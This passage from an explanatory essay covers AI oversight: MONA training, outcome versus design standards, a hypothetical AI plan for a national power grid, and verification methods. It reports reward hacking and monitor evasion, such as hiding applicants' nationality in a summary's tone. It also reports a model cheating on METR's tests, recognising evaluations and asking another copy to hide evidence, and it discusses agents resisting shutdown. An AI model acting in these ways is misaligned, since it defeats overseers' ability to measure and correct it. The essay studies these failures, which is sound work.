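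However, if the overseer gives both thorough and trivial tests 0.9, MONA provides no reason to prefer the thorough ones, and if trivial tests earn 0.95, the model will learn to write them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, a model has no incentive to influence the rewards for later steps but still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current step.

### Three environments built for cheating

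In a paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which a model could gain by cheating over several steps. They used the same feedback for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In the software environment, which is much like the example above, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the code, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward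 was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

In the second environment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each one without the applicant's nationality and then decide whether to lend, using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised references to nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

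Ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly perfect decisions and almost no penalties. The model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher whose income was $355 more than her expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but for an English teacher with identical finances, it stressed how little disposable income she had. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that it was using the hidden information. With MONA, the model scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

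The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid on which a program pushes boxes into a hole. It should push in one box, after which a camera ends the game. A program trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera with a box and score twice, but one trained with MONA did not. The researchers also let the program take a few later steps into account, and it became more likely to block the camera as the number of steps grew.

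Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in the first two environments even though it included feedback on steps. Training rewarded the model both for satisfying the judge of the first step and for preparing for the second, and it learned to do both. Process-based feedback may therefore offer little protection if training also rewards each step for its eventual results, because a model can learn to make a bad step look good.

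Basing the approval on outcomes caused the same failure. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether it was right. The model learned to put the nationality back into the tone of its summaries, because this helped the copy decide. Under MONA, the overseer therefore has to forecast the value of a step without seeing where it leads, as anyone who gives prior approval must.

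### Criticism of MONA and a small follow-up

Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, questioned what the software result proves, because trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones if the overseer had checked only for correctness. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably also gave somewhat higher scores to more comprehensive ones, although it was instructed to judge only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought their version was more realistic, since a person who can't fully evaluate a set of tests may still find trivial ones odd. But if his explanation is right, MONA's success depended on a judge that could at least partly recognise good tests.

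Filan also raised the AI researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer has to predict what will follow a step in order to approve it, and may predict wrongly. Suppose an AI system writes the opening of a book that will turn into propaganda for AI. A reader who expects the book to sell well may approve of the opening without realizing what the book will become. The approval then rewards the start of a bad long-term plan, even though the system is trained to look only one step ahead.

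In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that MONA gives no guarantees. Each step in a harmful series might look best to people, or a model might pursue long-term goals that training had never rewarded. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the software environment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers knew about this trick, so they could discourage it by penalising long programs.

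A commenter on the post wanted results from tasks the team had not chosen for being easy to hack. One of the developers agreed and said the team had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at the time. The team had since moved on to other projects.

There is little independent evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the original contrast using the developers' released data, without repeating their full neural network training. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

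MONA's overseer in that comparison had a perfect forecast of each step's value, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced it with a simple learned model that estimated whether an action belonged to intended or hacked behaviour. In the best run, the program never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak support for MONA's safety, because a program that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have improved performance or brought the hacking back.

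### What the overseer has to recognise

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. In their example of computer chip layout, a developer can measure a chip's area and power consumption and reward a model for improving them, without knowing how to arrange the parts. Judging each step would take an expert in chip layout. Their recommendation is close to the regulatory rule for choosing between outcome and design standards, and the training experiments support the part about when to use outcomes. Rewarding results worked well for final answers in mathematics. It failed when the measure covered only part of what people wanted, as with reasoning, or when the model could influence the measure, as with its own software tests.

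The second half is harder to apply, because an overseer who can't measure results may not know which steps are good. With MONA, the overseer's ability to recognize good long-term strategies limits how good the model's strategies can be. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Go has an exact measure of success, so AlphaGo could safely be trained on results and discover a move that no expert would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. They therefore don't recommend the method for current systems, but present it as a possible choice for much more capable ones, when people may have less trust in their measures of success.

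A model trained with MONA can still do things its overseer couldn't. If the overseer accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each possible step, a perfectly trained model will score at least as well as the expert, because it can search for better steps than the expert would have chosen. The gain depends on steps being easier to judge than to think of. They often are, but an overseer may be unable to judge a step whose purpose they don't understand.

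Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for an overseer to decide whether to approve a step. The safest is to approve it only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Approving steps that would help the model finish the task allows more plans, and they expect this to be the right choice in many cases. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, in which people bet on how well the step will turn out. But traders in the loan experiment might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bet on the summary without explaining why, which would lead the overseer to approve the hack.

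A model's written steps may also not fully describe what it is doing. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the computation happens inside the neural network, and the text need not reflect it. An overseer who approves the text has judged only the model's explanation. That may be enough for an arithmetic problem, but it is riskier where a model could gain by misleading the overseer.

The size of the steps also matters. An overseer can judge a single click more easily than a month's work, but approving every click takes a lot of time. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as no single step could do unacceptable harm. Nobody yet knows how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman system.

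## Superhuman AI plans: which condition fails

A person can usually judge one step of a school maths problem, but a long plan that no person could have written is much harder to judge. If the plan's results appear quickly and people can undo any damage, they can try it under an outcome standard and stop when something goes wrong. If it could do permanent harm, they have to recognise the danger before they start, because measuring the outcome would come too late. This is also true of plans written by people, and the usual response is often to insist on methods known to be safe. People may not have that option when the planner is much more capable than they are.

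### A plan for the power grid

Here, an AI system proposes a plan to people who could not have devised it themselves but must approve it before anyone carries it out.

Suppose a government asks an AI system to reorganise the national power grid so that electricity costs less and blackouts become rarer. The system proposes a 200-step plan that includes closing some power stations, installing batteries in thousands of new places and replacing the software that controls the flow of power. The system's own simulations show costs falling by a fifth. The grid operator's engineers know every type of equipment in the plan, but none of them would have thought of combining it this way.

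Regulators often oversee firms that know more than they do, but they can usually get the missing knowledge from someone else. Britain's offshore regulator can hire people who understand fires and explosions, and a food regulator can ask a microbiologist. If the AI system understands the grid better than any human engineer, there is no such expert to hire. The government could ask another AI system, but it would need a reason to trust that one.

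The AI systems of 2026 only partly resemble this case. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and did not believe it would enable fully automated AI research. A model that can't run a research programme alone is unlikely to produce a sound plan for a whole grid.

However, people already accept a lot of AI work that they haven't examined. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) observes that most software engineers let an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as writing text) finish a task however it sees fit, and intervene only if the result is unsatisfactory. These engineers could often check the work but don't want to spend the time. Fairly soon, they may not be able to understand it. *How to Count AIs* cites METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months,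 and more recently perhaps every four.

### Measuring results after approval

An outcome standard can work even though nobody can see a plan's results when they approve it, because regulators usually measure results afterwards, as the EPA did with sulphur dioxide.

The government could let the grid plan go ahead under a rule that the average customer must not lose power for more than an hour a year. Suppose a new battery-charging schedule then cuts off 50,000 homes for two hours. Engineers restore the old schedule and the operator compensates its customers. The government has learned something about the plan without anyone needing to understand the schedule beforehand.

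The rule gives much less protection if the harm is irreversible. Suppose the new control software destroys the grid's largest transformers, and manufacturers need two years to replace them. The operator could measure the blackout perfectly, but too late to help the people who needed electricity during those two years.

Delayed failures cause a similar problem. The plan might leave too little spare capacity for a cold spell that comes once in 20 years, and the government could approve many similar plans before the first one failed, as New Zealand's councils approved many leaky houses before the leaks were discovered.

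Some harms are also too large for any penalty to deter. An outcome standard influences the operator's choices in advance only if the operator expects to suffer for a bad result.

### Shavell on when liability fails

The economist Steven Shavell explained why large harms weaken this incentive. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) compares two ways of making people careful: letting victims sue after an accident (liability) and having the government set rules beforehand (safety regulation). Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

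Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put part of this argument into mathematics. A party spends an amount *x* on care, which reduces the probability *p*(*x*) that it will cause a harm of size *h*. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

But the party has assets of only *y*, and the chance that anyone will sue after an accident is *q*. It therefore minimises

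*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. The party takes the right amount of care only if a lawsuit is certain and it could pay for everything.

Suppose a grid collapse would cost the country £50 billion. The operator has assets of £2 billion, and there is an 80% chance that victims would sue. A £30 million precaution would reduce the probability of a collapse by one percentage point. That reduction is worth £500 million to the country, but it lowers the operator's expected payments by only £16 million, so the operator has no financial reason to take the precaution.

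Courts can correct for missed lawsuits by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the rule as *h*/*q*, the harm divided by the probability of liability. If a £100 million harm leads to liability only a quarter of the time, damages of £400 million restore the firm's incentive to avoid it. But raising damages doesn't strengthen that incentive for a firm that couldn't pay the lower amount.

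Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator can't see how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation does better than liability if the parties' assets are small enough, lawsuits are unlikely enough, or the parties are similar enough. Using both is often better still, but adding liability to regulation achieves nothing if the threat of liability is very weak.

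The strongest arguments for liability and for regulation both apply to the grid plan. The AI system has far more information than the government, which favours liability, and a collapse would cost far more than the operator could pay, which favours regulation. But Shavell's regulator knows how much each level of care reduces the chance of an accident and sets its standard accordingly, while a government that doesn't understand the grid plan lacks that knowledge.

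### Charging for near misses

One response is to make companies pay for the risk of a disaster, even if the disaster doesn't happen. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that tricks or coerces people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If a jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that is $20 million each in punitive damages, on top of compensation. A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though it could never pay for one.

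Weil acknowledges that American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that juries would struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. He replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. He also accepts a more serious limit, which is that the scheme doesn't work well if smaller warning failures are unlikely. If the operator switches the whole country to new control software on one day, the first failure could be the worst.

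Weil also proposes that legislators require AI companies to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. That would bring in a cautious outsider, but an insurer deciding whether to cover the grid plan would face the same question as the government. A proposal in Lawfare would make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't pay for. This would increase the assets available for compensation, but the damage from a large enough disaster could still exceed them.

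### What a penalty means for an AI planner

Fining the developer may make its staff more careful when they train and test the AI system. It is less clear whether a penalty can influence the system itself. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) notes that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so fines and prison would not obviously deter them. Developers could train agents to value these things, but he thinks this could backfire. An agent might then put its own money before its user's interests, or resist a shutdown to protect its freedom.

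Arbel and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that AI agents already adjust to costs and obstacles as they pursue a goal, and would adjust to legal penalties in the same way. If a penalty would set back an agent's goal by more than a harmful shortcut would advance it, a competent agent will avoid the shortcut, even if it has no feelings about punishment.

The penalty must still reach the right agent, which is difficult when AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose that agents act through a new type of company that humans own and AI systems run. Its property would include the computing power that the agents need, so they would have something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a similar argument about property, but also describes how an agent under sanction could clone itself and acquire new credentials. *Superintelligence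 and Law* (2026) describes other possible sanctions, including disabling an agent, removing it from a register and confiscating its assets.

The law would also have to change. It imposes duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break the law, as O'Keefe (2025) notes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*.

Penalties of this kind might work for agents that make thousands of small transactions, where courts could correct mistakes as they appeared. They offer much less protection against the grid plan. Someone would have to notice the harm, trace it to the planner and still have the power to impose a penalty. Kolt points out that shutting down an agent may be impractical where many people depend on it. If the AI system's software is running the grid, the government might have to cause a blackout to punish the system.

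### What 300 clean trials prove

The government could also test the AI system on many smaller or simulated grid plans before trusting it with the real one. The arithmetic is the same as for surprise checks on diesel exhaust. If the trials are independent and the failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A perfect record over 300 trials therefore gives the government 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

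For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

A 1% limit on the risk of failure may be good enough for battery schedules that engineers can reverse in an afternoon, but it offers little reassurance when failure could mean a national collapse. If 40 countries each adopted a plan with a 1% chance of disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 33%.

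The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A simulated grid contains only the weather, equipment faults and human mistakes that its designers thought to include. A plan may succeed only because the simulation gets some detail wrong, and thousands of successful runs would then repeat the same error. Trials on small grids may also miss dangers that appear only when millions of devices respond to one another.

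### When a model exploits the measurement

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard measurement can be even when a computer can score the results. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

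METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

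The estimate then depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Discard the attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

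The model behaved the same way in all three rows, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

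These METR figures measure the model's ability, not how safely it behaves, but a grid operator could have the same problem with a safety measure. If the operator's AI system helps classify power cuts, it could reduce the recorded number of failures by labelling some as planned maintenance.

A planner may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect tests, but a capable model may be able to recognise one from details of the task. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, and researchers have reported similar behaviour in other recent models. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will misbehave outside one, but it makes good test results less informative.

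Suppose an AI system recognises 90% of tests and always plans safely when it does. Only about 30 of the 300 clean trials then show how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from about 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the same 300 successes set no upper limit.

METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't normally get before a release. METR did its own evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account, although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

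### Why engineers may miss the danger

If the government can't rely on measurement, it could approve only methods it knows are safe, as the EPA did with asbestos. This is hard for a superhuman plan, partly because the best methods may be new. Engineers trust their settings for cutting off a faulty power line because operators have used similar ones through decades of storms. A new control method has no such history. The government could restrict the AI system to familiar methods, but it would lose many of the improvements that only the AI system could find.

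The steps can also affect one another. A plan with 200 steps has 19,900 possible pairs of steps. At ten minutes per pair, an engineer would need about two working years to check them all. There are also 1.3 million groups of three, which would take more than a century at the same rate. Most steps don't affect one another, and engineers can ignore those combinations. But they have to know which combinations are safe to ignore, and a new design may connect things that were previously separate.

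Harmless-looking steps can be dangerous together. Suppose the grid plan includes these three among its 200:

- To save money, the operator moves its backup control centre onto the same computer network as the main one.
- To respond faster to faults, it lets the control software change the safety settings at every substation.
- To reduce maintenance, it removes the old hand-operated switches.

Each step has a reasonable purpose, and a different specialist might approve each one. After all three, a single software fault could shut down the whole grid and disable both control centres, and crews would have no manual switches to restore power. Whoever controlled the software could also hold the country to ransom.

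An AI system could propose these steps by mistake, and a careful reviewer might notice. The danger is greater if developers have trained the system to produce plans that reviewers approve. Training then also favours bad plans whose faults reviewers miss, much as it favoured the loan summaries that hid applicants' nationality.

Some decisions are also impossible for anyone to judge in advance. In Kolt's example, an investment adviser's client may be unable to tell beforehand whether the advice is sound, because the necessary information or standards don't yet exist. How the grid's new prices would change people's electricity use might be equally hard to predict.

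### Whether checking is easier than devising

How badly the means condition fails depends on whether people can check plans they could not have devised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about superhuman AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if an AI plan were powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI, people could not safely check it before using it. A system better than people in a field can consider possibilities they can't follow, and people can't foresee all the consequences of what it proposes.

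Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied the same year that this claim was probably wrong and certainly too confident. He argued that in almost every area of research and development, checking a piece of work is much easier than producing it.

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Part of the grid plan is also easier to check than to find. The AI system may have searched billions of schedules to find one that meets demand every hour without overloading any line. Engineers can use ordinary software to check that schedule against a year of past demand, even if they could never have found it themselves.

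Other parts, such as the control software, are harder to check. To approve the software, engineers need to know that no combination of weather, faults and human error will make it shut down the grid. They can reject it if they find one such combination, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Checking for safety therefore requires searching for flaws, and an AI system that is better than people at searching for plans is probably also better at finding flaws, so it may know of a danger that the engineers would never think to look for.

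The evidence from existing technology is mixed. In DeepMind's experiment with school maths, a model trained only on whether answers were right became surprisingly good at recognising correct steps, which supports Christiano. However, the advisers who endorsed the Nimrod aircraft's safety case missed a fire hazard that a competent review would have revealed, and American meat inspectors routinely overlooked poor food-safety plans. Carelessness and understaffing contributed a lot to those failures, so better reviewers might have avoided them. But ordinary people also wrote those plans, and experts could see the faults once they looked properly.

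Christiano's comparison with research is also limited, because scientists mostly try to help others check their work and most of their mistakes are honest. An AI system that did the same could make a very complicated plan much easier to check by explaining it and pointing out its weakest parts. But a system that had learned to win approval by other means could explain the plan just as fluently while leaving out information that reviewers need to judge it.

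Yudkowsky's conclusion is too broad if it covers every plan that people couldn't have devised, because the claims in many such plans can be checked by calculation. It is more convincing for plans whose safety depends on nothing having been overlooked, especially when the planner might have reason to hide something. That group includes the control software but not most of the battery schedules.

### How much approval adds

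Even a fallible review can be worthwhile if it rejects unsafe plans much more often than safe ones. Suppose AI systems propose 10,000 plans, 95% of them safe, and reviewers approve 90% of the safe ones. The table compares the results when reviewers also approve 85% of the unsafe plans and when they approve only 10%.

| | Reviewers approve 85% of unsafe plans | Reviewers approve 10% of unsafe plans |
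|---|---|---|
| **Safe plans approved** | 8,550 of 9,500 | 8,550 of 9,500 |
| **Unsafe plans approved** | 425 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| **Share of approved plans that are safe** | 95.3% | 99.4% |

Approval by the weaker reviewers raises confidence in a plan only from 95% to 95.3%. They also reject 950 safe plans to stop 75 unsafe ones. The government could hold long hearings and collect many signatures and still learn almost nothing about the plan.

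In terms of odds, approval multiplies the odds that a plan is safe by

(share of safe plans approved) ÷ (share of unsafe plans approved).

Before review, the odds that a plan is safe are 19 to 1. Approval by the weaker review multiplies them by about 1.06, to roughly 20 to 1, and approval by the stronger one multiplies them by 9, to 171 to 1. For 99.9% of approved plans to be safe, reviewers who approve 90% of safe plans could approve at most about 1.7% of unsafe ones.

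Reviewers' approval can even lower confidence that a plan is safe. If an AI system has learned to make unsafe plans especially attractive, reviewers might approve 95% of the unsafe plans but only 90% of the safe ones. Approval would then reduce confidence from 95% to 94.7%.

The government can't easily tell which of these situations it is in. To measure how many unsafe plans its reviewers approve, it has to know which plans are unsafe. Engineers could deliberately add mistakes to some plans and count how many the reviewers caught, but this would only test for mistakes that people had thought of. The starting figure of 95% is also uncertain, because it comes from the planner's past record, which has the same limits as any series of clean trials.

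### Which failure decides

The two conditions can hold for some parts of the grid plan and fail for others.

| Part of the plan | Can people measure harm in time to correct it? | Can people recognise a safe method? | What they can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replace old cables with the same type** | Yes | Yes | Either kind of standard |
| **Try a new battery schedule in one town** | Yes | No | An outcome standard |
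| **Install fire protection of a proven type at a major substation** | No, because serious fires are too rare | Yes | A design standard |
| **Put new software in control of the whole grid** | No | No | Neither |

In the second row, it doesn't matter much that nobody understands the schedule, because the operator can go back to the old one. A government that insisted on understanding every such step would give up useful improvements for little extra safety. The same reasoning applies to many everyday uses of AI, provided people measure the right things and the system can't interfere with the measurements.

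In the last row, measurement fails because a bad result could be permanent, which would also be true if a human engineer had written the software. The government could usually find other engineers who knew enough to judge a human's design, but it may find nobody who can judge a superhuman one, so the value of approval depends on the means condition. If reviewers can recognise an unsafe design, they can approve the plan with some confidence without waiting for results. If they can't, the AI system's good record and the operator's promise to pay are not enough to justify going ahead.

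A management-based rule, which Coglianese and Lazer recommend when both conditions fail, would add little here. The government could ask the AI system to analyse the dangers of its own proposal, but the government would be no better able to judge that analysis than the proposal itself.

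## Proposals for making AI plans checkable

When an AI system proposes new control software for a national grid, people may be unable either to measure the harm in time or to recognise a safe design. Researchers have proposed several ways to make at least one of these possible. An operator can carry out the plan in small stages and measure each result, or demand a mathematical proof that the chance of harm is low. Other AI systems can criticise the plan, and rules can forbid particular actions. Mathematical papers that OpenAI published in October 2026 show that a computer can verify some results even when few people can follow the reasoning. But most plans, unlike mathematical proofs, include claims about weather, equipment or people. If nobody can judge those claims, governments can still regulate how developers build and test the planner, though this mostly means trusting the developers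 and auditors instead.

### Carrying out a plan in stages

The grid operator could install the new software in one district instead of the whole country, keep the old system ready to take over, and count power cuts for a year before expanding further. Approval of each later stage would then rest partly on measurements, and nobody would have to understand the software.

This works only if harm appears before the operator moves on. Suppose the operator starts with one district and doubles the number every month, and a fault takes three months to show. By the time the first district fails, eight have the software. Rare conditions are harder to wait for. Even if the operator spreads the work over ten years, there is about a 60% chance that a once-in-20-years cold spell won't occur in that time.

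Someone also has to watch each stage. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) reports that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. The backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone.

Some steps can't be undone, but the operator can often reorder a plan to put them last. In the three-step example, removing the hand-operated switches made a software fault much more dangerous. If the operator keeps the switches until the software has run everywhere for several years, it pays for more maintenance but can still restore power by hand. Its engineers must know which old equipment makes a stage reversible, so even staged execution requires some understanding of how the plan works.

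A time limit can also help. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting an AI system run for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The paper also recommends monitoring for signs that the predictions behind a plan were wrong. Because switching off a controller can be dangerous, as in a moving car, it calls for a trustworthy backup that can take over. For the grid, that could be the old control system, provided the operator maintains it and keeps staff who know how to use it.

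### Proving that the chance of harm is low

For steps that nobody can safely try first, Dalrymple and colleagues propose replacing the measured outcome with a calculated limit on the chance of harm. They call this family of methods *guaranteed safe AI* and rank versions of its three parts by how much safety each version would provide if it worked.

| Part | What it does for the grid plan | A weak version | A strong version |
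|---|---|---|---|
| **World model** | Predicts how equipment, weather and people would respond to each action | An opaque simulator that a computer has learned from data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| **Safety specification** | States what is acceptable, such as a yearly chance of national collapse below 1 in 100,000 | The intuitions of a group of judges | Comprehensive rules in a formal language |
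| **Verifier** | Works out whether the plan meets the specification, assuming the world model is right | A few improvised tests | A proof that the chance of failure is no higher than a stated figure |

The government would then know that, if the world model is right, the chance of collapse is below 1 in 100,000. It wouldn't need to know how the AI system devised the plan or see inside the system. This applies an outcome standard to a prediction, but the prediction is much more rigorous than those a developer's simulation usually provides.

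The result depends heavily on the condition that the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error (*ε*), a 200-step plan has only about an 82% chance of being free of errors. To raise that to 99.9%, *ε* would have to be about 1 in 200,000. The proof could be flawless in both cases. Somebody also has to estimate *ε*, because the proof doesn't provide it.

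### Who builds and checks the world model

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or can control the operating conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing them by hand may be impossible for systems that deal directly with people or the world economy. In those cases, an AI system would have to learn the model from data or write it as a program, and human experts would audit what they could.

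This brings back part of the original problem, because an expert can overlook a missing cause in a world model as easily as a missing danger in a plan. If the same AI system produces both, one false belief can make the plan dangerous and make the model show it as safe. Regulators had similar trouble with the German banks' models, which they approved one at a time, missing errors that were obvious once economists pooled the results.

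Still, a model should often be easier to check than a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Engineers could use one model of the grid to check thousands of plans, and they could test the model against past winters. Outside critics could dispute its assumptions before anyone had a plan to defend. The overseer would need to know how the grid behaves, which is easier than knowing which of the possible plans is safe. Engineers largely know how cables and transformers behave, but they know much less about how customers would react to new prices.

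Instead of predicting exactly what people will do, the model can allow a range of behaviour, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe for all of it. If that range includes every driver charging an electric car at the same moment, the proof covers that case, but the verifier may reject every affordable plan. A narrower range lets more plans through but makes it more likely that people will do something the proof doesn't cover. Humans have to choose the range by judging what could happen.

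Critics of this approach say that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Even if that is true, people may not be able to audit such a model. Their most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. If nobody can build an adequate model for the control software, that is a reason to withhold approval.

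There is little practical evidence so far. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is a position paper that outlines eight possible applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Researchers have solved some simple cases of code translation. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), learned world models that computers can formally analyse are still a vision, although the paper cites early results on learning models with measurable error.

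### Mathematics that a computer can check

Computers can already check mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean.

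With a Lean proof, the outcome that matters is whether the theorem is true, and people can verify that without following the method. A program checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a program can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code. People who understand and trust that code don't have to understand the proof, which might run to thousands of pages.

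They do have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, because Lean would still pass a correct proof of the wrong statement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on unsolved mathematics, says it can be confident in a proof that passes Lean's checks as long as the problem is stated correctly. In one of its tests, an AI system wrote the formal statements for 18 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI warns that those statements may contain errors.

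The manuscripts without Lean proofs needed human readers to check them. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. The error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it had found the problem in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts.

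Finding such errors takes a lot of expert time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven of interest and one formally verified. Another mathematician reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unverified proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

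Even a verified result can come with a misleading explanation. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

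Mathematicians can tolerate that mismatch, but it would matter a great deal for the grid. If a computer verified one version of the plan while officials read and approved a summary of another, the officials would not know what they had approved. The operator would also have to make sure it carried out the version the computer had checked.

### Why most plans are not like proofs

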